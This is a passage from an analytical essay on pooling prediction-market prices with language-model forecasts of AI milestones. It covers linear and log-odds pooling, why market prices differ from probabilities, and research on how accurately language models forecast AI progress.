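*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, using 1,121 pairs of LLM forecasters from the records of ForecastBench. None of the pairs included a market price. An equal average scored at least as well as both members in 65.7% of the pairs. Under the identity, that happens only when the gap between the members' scores is no more than half of D, so the gap was larger than that in about a third of the pairs. With fitted weights, the share rose to 95.7%, but these weights didn't have to sum to one, so some of the improvement may have come from scaling forecasts up or down rather than combining them.

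Octagon's HLE page gives a first indication of D for AI milestones. On eight of its contracts, the gaps are no more than three percentage points, so D for those eight is at most 0.0009. Averaging could then beat the better source by at most about 0.0002. Averaging can help more when the model's forecasts are further from the price, but only if they tend to differ from it in the right direction.

### Averaging log-odds instead

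Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) traces the linear pool back to Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits to Peter Hammond, citing Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), a standard review of the subject. For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), takes the weighted average, and converts the result back to a probability.

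The two methods barely differ for moderate probabilities. With a market price of 0.40, a model forecast of 0.60 and w = 0.3, the linear pool gives 0.460 and the logarithmic pool 0.4595. The choice matters when one forecast is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a milestone has a market price of 0.02 and a model forecast of 0.30, again with w = 0.3:

| Forecast | Probability | Score if Yes | Score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
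| Market price | 0.020 | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |
| Model forecast | 0.300 | 0.4900 | 0.0900 |
| Linear pool | 0.104 | 0.8028 | 0.0108 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.048 | 0.9055 | 0.0023 |

The linear pool is more than five times the market price of 2%, while the logarithmic pool is much closer to it. Which pool is better depends on whether such a low price was justified. The logarithmic pool has the better expected score if the true chance is below 7.6%, halfway between the two pools.

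The logarithmic pool's sensitivity to extreme forecasts is also a weakness. A price of 0 forces the pool to 0, whatever the model's forecast. Using the zero shown for Kalshi's untraded "at least 70%" contract would have had this effect. The linear pool would also have been too low, but still above 0. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a case that favors averaging log-odds, in which one of five runs of the same model fails. If the other four give 95% and the failed run counts as 50%, the ordinary average drops by 9 percentage points and the log-odds average by only about 4.

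The Brier identity does not hold when forecasts are averaged in log-odds. In the table, if the answer is Yes, picking a source at random gives an expected score of 0.8193. The linear pool beats that, as it must, but the logarithmic pool does worse.

*Combining Predictors* gives a separate mathematical identity for the logarithmic pool under Kullback–Leibler error, which corresponds to scoring a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Someone who scores milestone forecasts that way has less reason to prefer the linear pool.

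The best theoretical argument for averaging log-odds is that the result is the same whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are pooled. Suppose a developer publishes a result that is ten times as likely if the milestone will be reached as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the market price from 2% to 16.9% and the model forecast from 30% to 81.1%. The linear pool of the updated forecasts is 36.2%, but updating the old linear pool of 10.4% gives 53.7%. The logarithmic pool, which averages log-odds, gives 33.7% in either order. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) studies the methods with this property, which statisticians call external Bayesianity.

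Dietrich and List find the property compelling when forecasters share the same information, and much less so when each has evidence of its own. If two forecasters reach 90% from separate evidence, the combined evidence probably supports a higher figure, but both pools return 90%. A market and a language model fall between these cases because they share much public information, but the traders also have some private information. Neither pool is clearly right for them. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) also showed, in *Combining probability forecasts*, that a linear pool needs recalibration even when its inputs are calibrated.

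### Keeping a series of deadlines consistent

AI milestones often come with several deadlines, and here the linear pool has a clear advantage. The chance of reaching a milestone by June cannot exceed the chance of reaching it by December. If the market prices and the model forecasts both respect this, so does the linear pool, provided it uses the same w for both dates:

(1 − w)m_June + wl_June ≤ (1 − w)m_Dec + wl_Dec.

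Each term on the left is no larger than the matching term on the right. The same argument applies to score thresholds, such as 85% and 90% on HLE. Averaging does not repair inputs that were already inconsistent.

Averaging log-odds with a common weight keeps the deadlines in order too. What it fails to preserve is the arithmetic between them. Here are some invented forecasts for 2027, with w = 0.3:

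| Event | Market | Model | Linear pool | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by June | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.155 | 0.101 |
| Reached from July to December | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.305 | 0.300 |
| Reached by December | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The first two rows add up to the third in the linear column, but in the log-odds column they add up to 0.401 instead of 0.460. An analyst can avoid this contradiction by applying the logarithmic pool to the three possibilities (by June, July to December, and not by December) and rescaling the results to sum to one. But the chance by December is then 0.423, almost four percentage points lower, only because the year was split in two.

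Dietrich and List present a theorem showing that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only methods that meet two conditions: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the forecasts for that event, and if all forecasters give the same probabilities, the pool returns those probabilities.

The theorem also requires the same weights for every event, which is a problem if the model should get more weight at some horizons than at others. Suppose the market prices are 0.35 for a June deadline and 0.40 for a December deadline, and the model forecasts are 0.58 and 0.60. A model weight of 0.5 for June gives 0.465, and a weight of 0.1 for December gives 0.42, so the earlier deadline gets the higher probability. Anyone who varies the weight by horizon has to check for such reversals and correct them.

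## What a market price says about an AI milestone

The pooling formulas treat the market price as a probability. For AI milestones, the price can differ from the probability by several percentage points even when traders have sensible beliefs, and the contract may cover a different event from the one the analyst is asking about. A pool that gives the market 70% of the weight includes 70% of any such error.

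### AI contracts in 2026

The most actively traded AI contracts are bets on which company will lead a leaderboard on a given date. 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that in mid-October 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. Meta's price had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after the company released its Muse Wonder models. These contracts usually rely on Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

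Kalshi has a longer-dated contract on a different leaderboard, LiveBench, whose questions are regularly rewritten. The contract settles on which company's model has the highest coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. In late August, traders were bidding almost 60 cents for Anthropic, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a 35% chance, slightly below OpenAI's.

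An article in Asterisk (2026) puts the total volume on questions about which labs will have the top models at $25 million. It judges these markets too low in quality to inform decisions, partly because Arena relies on votes rather than task scores. The article's author runs FutureSearch, which provides AI forecasters, and so has a commercial interest in the comparison.

Capability thresholds attract much less money. The Polymarket figures below, from different times in 2026, come from the tracking sites Struct and Accrue and from a copy of Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*

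| Event | Price of Yes | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June 2026 | 87% | $1.9 million |
| Leaderboard lists a Claude model at 45% or more on HLE by June 30 | 23% | $136,000 |
| Leaderboard lists an OpenAI GPT model at 50% or more on HLE by June 30 | about 12% | $29,000 |
| An AI wins gold at the 2026 International Math Olympiad | 82% | $6,000 |
| Alibaba has the top-ranked model by December 31 | 9% | $0 |

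Total volume also flatters a market that has gone quiet. Five contracts on how high the top Arena score will go by the end of 2026 had a combined volume of $95,000, but only $38 of it came in the preceding 24 hours, according to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*

Manifold uses play money and lets anyone write a question, so it covers milestones that the real-money exchanges leave out. In July 2025, its market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% with 173 traders. (The Millennium problems are seven mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each.) Manifold's traders compete more for reputation than for income, so they have less reason to spend time correcting a bad price.

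Metaculus also covers AI milestones, but its figures are crowd forecasts, not market prices. Just before an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the Metaculus community expected a solution around 2035, and in July it had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many forecasters there don't update their numbers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Traders can profit by correcting an outdated market price, whereas an outdated Metaculus forecast stays in the pool until its author returns, although the platform gives newer forecasts more weight.

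### Why a price differs from a probability

The bid–ask spread alone can leave the implied probability uncertain by several percentage points. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered Yes on $1.50–1.75 trillion at 68.3 cents and No at 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents amounts to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, so anyone who believed the chance was between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to trade. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 65.5%. This contract concerns a company's finances, and its volume of $319,000 was more than ten times that of the OpenAI contract on HLE.

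On that HLE contract, Struct recorded four consecutive trades in June 2026, none worth much more than $2. The first two, about seven hours before the page's snapshot, implied Yes prices of 29 and 22 cents. The other two, in the hour before the snapshot, were at about 12 cents. Open offers totaled only $370, so a few dollars could have moved the price. Fees mattered little by comparison, at $41 on $29,000 of trading.

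Some prices have very little trading behind them. Orrery's *Resolution Risk* shows a contract on whether a Kimi model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, will score 55% on HLE in 2026. Its price was 37 cents, with no trades in the preceding day. In another machine-written page, Octagon AI recorded a fall from 40% to 16% on February 10, 2026, in the price of a Kalshi contract on the next Millennium Prize, and found no news to explain it. If no news caused the fall, at least one of those two prices was far from the true probability.

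Contracts on unlikely outcomes also tend to be overpriced. According to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper*, researchers at the Centre for Economic Policy Research found this on Kalshi in politics, entertainment and economics, in both busy and quiet markets. Economists call this favorite–longshot bias, because traders overvalue long shots and undervalue favorites. The Polymarket page that gave Alibaba 9% looks like an example. Twelve companies on it had prices between 7% and 21%, for a total of 132%. The total can exceed 100% because more than one company can reach first place during the year. But taken literally, the prices imply that an average of 1.3 of these twelve outsiders would lead Arena at some point in the remaining seven months or so.

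Long deadlines cause a separate distortion, because a trade ties up money until the contract pays out. Suppose a milestone two years away has a true chance of 3%, while its Yes contract trades at 6 cents. Someone who knows the true chance can buy No at 94 cents and receive 97 cents on average two years later, a return of 3.2% in total, or 1.6% a year. A safe investment at 4% a year would turn 94 cents into $1.017, which is more than the $1 the No contract pays if it wins. The informed trader therefore has no reason to buy No, and the price can stay at 6 cents.

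The same reasoning gives a range of prices that an informed trader will leave alone. If the true chance is q, the safe annual rate is r and the contract has T years to run, then buying No beats the safe investment only when Yes costs more than

1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T,

and buying Yes does so only when it costs less than

q/(1 + r)^T.

In the example, the limits are 10.3 cents and 2.8 cents. The gap between them is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T, regardless of the true probability. At a 4% rate, the gap is 7.5 cents for a two-year contract, 2.3 cents for seven months and 0.3 cents for one month. Tied-up money is therefore a serious problem for a contract that runs to 2030 but negligible for the HLE question in December.

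Interest on open positions removes this distortion if it matches the safe rate, because the trader no longer loses interest by waiting. Kalshi began paying it in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a similar reward on some long-dated contracts in 2025. Rates and eligibility change, so an analyst has to check a contract's terms before assuming that a cheap long shot is overpriced for this reason.

### Which event the contract covers

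HLE contracts differ in whose score counts. Kalshi's uses the exam makers' website, according to Octagon, and Polymarket's Claude contract uses Scale AI's leaderboard, according to the rules Accrue reproduces. The running question accepts the developer's own score. The Kalshi midpoint of 14.5 cents in May was therefore the price of a related but different event. An analyst who used it as m in the pool would have understated the chance if developers report higher scores than the exam makers do, or report them sooner.

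The gap between reaching a milestone and meeting a contract's terms is wider for solved problems. According to Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, Kalshi's contract pays when the Clay Mathematics Institute officially announces a prize. In June 2026, traders gave a 3% chance that this would happen before 2027. In September, OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The 3% may still prove a good forecast, because official recognition could take years.

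The contract also requires "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample". The Navier–Stokes prize goes to whoever proves that the equations always have smooth solutions or finds a case where they don't. OpenAI's agents found such a case, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, according to Smithsonian Magazine. It is debatable whether this counts as a counterexample under Kalshi's rules, so someone who correctly predicted the breakthrough could still lose the bet.

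Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires publication in a prestigious journal, so the computer-checked proof of November 2026 doesn't settle it until one prints the proof. The Math Olympiad contract has a broad title, but its rules, which Struct reproduces, name two competitions for AI systems as the sources for resolving it. An AI could earn a gold-medal score without entering either. The price of a contract on whether a company will declare that it has built artificial general intelligence depends on the company's lawyers and marketing staff as well as its models.

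Leaderboard contracts also differ in their settlement rules. Arena has a "style control" setting that adjusts for features such as the length and formatting of answers. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes a contract settled with style control on, while the contracts on Arena scores use the ranking with it off. One Polymarket contract breaks ties between companies alphabetically. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gives the example of Google beating xAI in a tie.

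On Kalshi's LiveBench question, all nine contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. The expert panel gave that a 9.5% chance, and in August an unlisted company, Abacus.AI, had the fifth-best model. It would therefore be a mistake to rescale the nine prices to add up to 100%, as analysts often do with such groups, because that would spread the unlisted companies' probability among the listed ones.

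In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audits 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions and argues that a benchmark score depends on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts and tools the tester gives the model, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. If a contract names only a benchmark, a score and a deadline, whoever runs the leaderboard decides the other conditions.

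A new version of a benchmark can be enough to shift a milestone. The testing organization METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured under both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the fitted line has a slope of 1.206, so a horizon four times another model's under version 1.0 would be about 5.3 times as long under version 1.1. With only seven systems, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 4.1 to 6.9. A contract on a time horizon in hours therefore needs to specify the version, or its traders are also betting on METR's revisions.

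Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and constantly game their resolution criteria. The gaming charge is harsh, since some of the odd wording is meant to avoid disputes. Either way, the model has to answer the contract's exact question, with the full rules in its prompt. Otherwise, part of the disagreement D arises because the market and the model are forecasting different events.

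### How accurate prices have been

Kalshi's researchers published the largest recent study, covering 2.3 million bets from 2021 to mid-2026. *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports Brier scores of 0.02 just before a market closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. Kalshi has an interest in a good result, but the underlying data are public.

These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because a Brier score depends on how many of the contracts were long shots. In a group of nine contracts with exactly one winner, like the LiveBench one if a listed company wins, someone who knows nothing and puts 1/9 on each scores 0.099, barely worse than 0.09. Kalshi's mix of contracts is different, and without a baseline for it, we can't tell from 0.09 how much traders knew three months ahead.

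Accuracy also varied widely by subject. It was highest for elections and economic indicators and weaker for sports and mention markets. The earnings-call contracts fit this pattern, since their prices scored 0.1402 only a week ahead, much worse than Kalshi's average at three months. Hoffman reports no separate figure for AI, so it would be unwise to assume that AI contracts are closer in accuracy to interest-rate contracts than to keyword contracts.

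Asterisk's analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket prices found that, among markets lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading volume were more accurate. It found no significant relationship for shorter markets. Contracts on AI benchmark thresholds often run for months with only a few thousand dollars in trading volume, so they are probably among the less accurate long-running markets, though the analysis didn't test AI contracts separately.

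The classic record on AI questions comes from the Metaculus crowd. In an older analysis, Metaculus scored its community forecast on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and got a Brier score of 0.207. A version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records, and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. Critics had called the community's performance close to chance. Metaculus replied with a simulation in which a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts would score worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The score is therefore consistent with good calibration, but the simulation also implies that the crowd found most of these questions hard to predict. Many of the questions were about funding, laws or company strategy, so this is only partly a record on capability milestones.

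More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from a panel called LEAP and other sources in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table adds the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
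| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | About 2035 (Metaculus) | November 2026 |

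These misses are less independent than they look. Todd says he missed partly because he didn't know whether a speedup in AI progress that began in 2024 would last. If other forecasters were unsure too, the fact that it lasted explains much of the table, and a slowdown would reverse all the errors together. Forecasters did better on slower-moving questions, and most correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

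None of the forecasts in the table is a market price, and the few prices available err in both directions. In May 2025, traders in Manifold's market *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* put a 55% chance on a model passing 50% by the end of the year. They were too optimistic about AI, since no model did, and the price had fallen to 11% by December. Traders were too pessimistic about AI in Manifold's market on the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2025, its 20 traders put 86% on "No proof" by 2028 and only 11% on a proof by AI or by a human and an AI together.

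Real-money traders were also slow to react on mathematics, and may then have overreacted. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie on a contract about whether anyone will resolve P versus NP, the central open problem of theoretical computer science, before 2028. Its price rose from 5% to over 50% within a week in November 2026. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction. Traders also gave a 16% chance to a verified answer in the remaining 37 days of 2026, which he considers too high, while the prices for 2029 and later looked too low. Kim and colleagues used prices from a week before each call. On P versus NP, a price that old would have been off by some 45 points, far more than any choice of model weight could correct.

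A low price on an ambitious AI milestone is hard to correct. Favorite–longshot bias and tied-up money suggest that a price of 5% is too high, but the recent record of underestimating AI suggests that it is too low. Too few contracts on AI milestones have resolved to estimate the size of either effect reliably, so subtracting a standard long-shot correction could make the forecast worse.

### Trading by insiders

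There is little public evidence of trading by AI-company staff. Asterisk mentions that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction-market platforms, but gives no details of the trades. According to Octagon, Kalshi's rules for the HLE contract bar trading by people with inside information and by employees of the organization that supplies the result. Prosecution may become a stronger deterrent. The law firm Steptoe reported in 2026 that Jay Clayton, then US Attorney in Manhattan, expected more cases involving prediction markets.

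Insider trading makes a price more accurate, at the expense of whoever takes the other side. This matters most for questions that resolve within weeks, such as which company will lead Arena at the end of the month. Somebody at a company about to release a model already knows the release date and roughly how good the model is, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what AI will achieve by 2030.

Insiders also have more reason to trade when more money is on offer. An insider could make a worthwhile profit on a contract with $1.9 million in volume, but the possible gain on one with $370 in standing offers is hardly worth the risk of losing a job. Prices on benchmark thresholds therefore probably contain less inside information than leaderboard prices, even though employees know the benchmark scores just as early. If regular traders suspect that insiders are present, they protect themselves by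 offering worse prices, which widens the spread.

Low volume also makes it cheap to push a price in the wrong direction. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) describes large traders using positions to create a story about the likely outcome of elections, wars or climate events, though none of its examples involves AI.

A trade based on inside information can look the same to outsiders as a careless or manipulative one, because the price moves without any news in both cases. Suppose a price jumps overnight from 0.20 to 0.60 while a blind model forecast stays at 0.20. With a model weight of 0.3, the pooled forecast is 0.48. If the buyer knew the answer was Yes, the Brier score is 0.16 for the price alone and 0.27, which is worse, for the pool. If the jump was noise and the true chance is still 20%, the expected scores are 0.32 for the price and 0.24 for the pool. The pool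 is the better forecast unless the chance that the buyer knew is above about 43%.

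## What a language model can forecast about AI progress

An analyst can look up a market price, but somebody has to produce the language-model forecast, and the forecast's accuracy depends heavily on how they do it.

### How a forecast is made

Most serious forecasting systems put an ordinary language model inside a "scaffold", which *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes as a program that uses prompts and tools to lead the model through a long research process. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, the choice of scaffold matters much more once all competitors use leading models.

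The simplest scaffold is a prompt and a summary of the news. Metaculus gives all its own test bots the same prompt. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. The prompt also recommends putting extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". For an AI benchmark this advice is ambiguous, because the status quo could be a record that stays at 74.2% or one that keeps rising at its usual pace. Anyone who adapts the prompt for milestones should specify the second meaning.

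A base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, gives the model a starting point. For the HLE question, the base rate could be the share of past seven-week periods in which the record rose by at least 5.8 points. Periods from 2025 would make that share too high, since the early gains came when most of the exam was still unsolved.

The best-documented full system is the *AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model research the question separately, and each one chooses its next search after reading the results of the last. Bridgewater's researchers compared this adaptive search with a fixed set of three queries, using two search engines and questions from ForecastBench:

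| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Fixed queries, weaker engine | 0.1217 |
| Adaptive search, weaker engine | 0.1182 |
| Fixed queries, stronger engine | 0.1174 |
| Adaptive search, stronger engine | 0.1140 |

Poor search barely improved the forecasts. Good search helped far more on live prediction markets in August 2025, where the answers couldn't leak because they didn't exist yet. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it (lower is better). AI milestones probably resemble these markets more than the average ForecastBench question, because a benchmark record can change every month.

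Averaging repeated forecasts also helps. A single run scored 0.1182, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. By the identity for averages, the difference of 0.0042 is the mean squared distance between single runs and their average, so a run was typically about 6.5 percentage points from the average. On a larger set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs. Taking the median worked equally well. When a language model read all ten answers and wrote a final forecast, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave outliers too much weight. A supervising model that ran new searches where the runs disagreed scored 0.1125, slightly better than the average.

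Averaging can't correct an error that every run shares, such as reliance on an outdated leaderboard. Adding models from other companies may also help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the biases of language models and those of human forecasters on questions from before ChatGPT. It suggests that the models inherited these biases from human writing.

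### General skill in late 2026

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The strongest claim that AI has caught up comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for current information, discards anything irrelevant or old, and combines several models' forecasts. A test of whether it was less accurate than superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the tests for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind gave 0.14 to 0.16. None of these results is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

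Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them, a method it concedes becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also thinks the questions are too easy to settle from data, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. That objection is weaker for AI milestones, because many of them are also questions about a published number.

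The complaint that models copy market prices matters more when their forecasts are pooled with those prices, because a copied price adds no new information to the average. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts in earlier ForecastBench results correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown. It also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on interest-rate decisions while relying heavily on market-based trackers.

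Metaculus avoids both problems by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their lead had already fallen from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026, so Good Judgment's remark that the professionals always win "by a large margin" is out of date.

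A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so an analyst should average only a few good forecasters. In summer, humans still held the top four individual places, ahead of every bot.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now considers them close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results point the same way. None of these headline results isolates AI progress, however, and the spring tournament's questions ranged from Tesla deliveries to elections.

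### Forecasts of scientific advances and benchmark records

The largest relevant test is CUSP, introduced in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. The researchers turned the advances into yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions about which method would succeed, requests for a date, and open-ended design problems. They scored six models on advances published after each model's training data ended, so the models were forecasting events in their future, although the researchers already knew the outcomes.

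GPT-5.4 picked the right method 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the yes-or-no questions, it was right only 49.1% of the time. The best of the six models scored 52.6% on these questions, below the 57% it would have scored by answering No to all of them.

The yes-or-no questions are a poor match for AI milestones, so the bad result on them is weak evidence about milestone forecasts. Many are true findings with one detail altered so that the answer becomes No. One asks whether a class of drugs will enhance morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its side effects, and the altered version describes drugs that don't enhance pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered No to the first and Yes to the second, and was wrong both times. A forecaster can get such questions wrong and still judge sensibly whether a benchmark score will pass 80%. The altered claims also count as false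 only because the original paper doesn't support them, so a few may be true.

Predicting dates is closer to what a milestone forecast needs. Wu and colleagues scored models' predicted dates by e^(−0.1|Δt|), where Δt is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1 and an error of a year scores 0.30. The models did best on AI, averaging 0.481, compared with 0.198 to 0.286 in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. A constant error of about seven months would give the same average as the AI score. An error that large could be tolerable for a question about 2030, but not for a deadline seven weeks away.

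The researchers also compared the models with a baseline that always gives the average date of the events being tested. On GPT-5.4's questions, the baseline scored 0.857 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.270. The baseline had an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known that average in advance. The events in those questions also all fell within about seven months, so the average date was never far off.

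Human volunteers did better than GPT-4o at forecasting 100 AI advances when both had the same evidence. The volunteers answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and scored 0.65 against 0.54 on dates. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the volunteers took part after many of the advances had become public. Telling them to skip anything they recognized can't have removed all of that advantage.

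In April 2026, Wu and colleagues told the six models the HLE record at the time, 64.7% with tools, and asked what it would be on three dates that were still in the future. This is the part of CUSP most useful for the running example.

| Model | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.5% | 72% | 78% |
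| LLaMA 3.3 | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS | 75% | 73% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 72% | 78% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% on November 9, so the October forecasts were about right, perhaps slightly high. The later forecasts already look low, because by that date the record had passed four of the six forecasts for April 2027 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecast for October 2027. GPT-OSS also predicted that the record would fall from 75% to 73%, which is impossible. All of these forecasts are single numbers without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from them.

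### Predicting results that already exist

Several other studies that sound like forecasts of AI progress test whether a model can guess a result that someone has already measured. They help estimate how well a particular system will do on a particular benchmark, which is one part of a milestone question.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025), language models read descriptions of benchmarks, with names and results removed, and predicted how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. On results from 2025, GPT-5 missed by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students missed by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average on those questions. GPT-5 was clearly better than the alternatives, but an error of almost 15 points is too large to help predict whether a record will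 rise from 74.2% to 80%.

Knowing which system is taking the test helps much more. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, gave three current models sample questions and a few facts about each system. The models put 77% to 80% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 64% for simply assuming that the newer system was better. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well with only the system's name as with the full description.

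Language models are less able to rank AI systems by performance when the systems are new. On benchmarks released after its training ended, Opus 5.5 ordered only two percentage points more pairs correctly than release dates did, and the difference could be chance. GPT-4.1, an older model, had a 21-point advantage over release dates before its training cutoff but did four points worse than them after it. The system that matters for a milestone is often not yet released. Once it is, its published scores on other benchmarks predict its performance better than its name does. Such scores ordered 83% of the newest systems correctly, so they belong in the prompt.

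*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill closer to research judgment. Three AI models proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, and ran them. Five models then predicted the new scores from the code and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half of their variation with the outcomes. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13.

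The five models' predictions of change were, if anything, too large, although Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate how large the changes will be. They fitted predictions as a function of outcomes and found slopes below 1, with 0.61 for Opus 5.5. But a forecaster with incomplete information should have a slope below 1. Someone who knows nothing should predict the average every time, which gives a slope of zero, and perfectly calibrated predictions have a slope equal to R². Opus 5.5's slope is higher than its R² of 0.49. Fitting outcomes as a function of predictions instead gives a slope of 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80, so when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8 units. The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models.

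### Extrapolating the trend

A forecaster can also extend a trend line without using a language model. This takes little effort and is easy to check, so a language model's forecast isn't worth much unless it is more accurate.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the language models did beat a straight-line extrapolation. The record rose from 8.3% at the exam's launch in January 2025 to 64.7% in April 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches about 87% in October 2026, far above both the actual scores and all six forecasts. The line overshoots partly because the first score was achieved without tools and the later one with them, but more because progress slowed once most of the exam was solved, as the models had predicted.

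The line depends heavily on where it starts. The two extrapolations below both run from Fable 5.2's 74.2% on November 9 to December 31, 2026. The probabilities are based on normally distributed extrapolation errors with an invented standard deviation of four points.

| Pace measured since | Points per month | Record on December 31 | Chance of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.1 | 79.4% | 44% |
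| April 2026 | 1.4 | 76.5% | 19% |

The recent pace seems more relevant, but it is calculated from only two scores. Records also rise in jumps when companies release models, so a single announcement could settle the question. The forecast depends as much on the assumed error as on the trend line. With a standard deviation of two points instead of four, the 19% falls to 4%.

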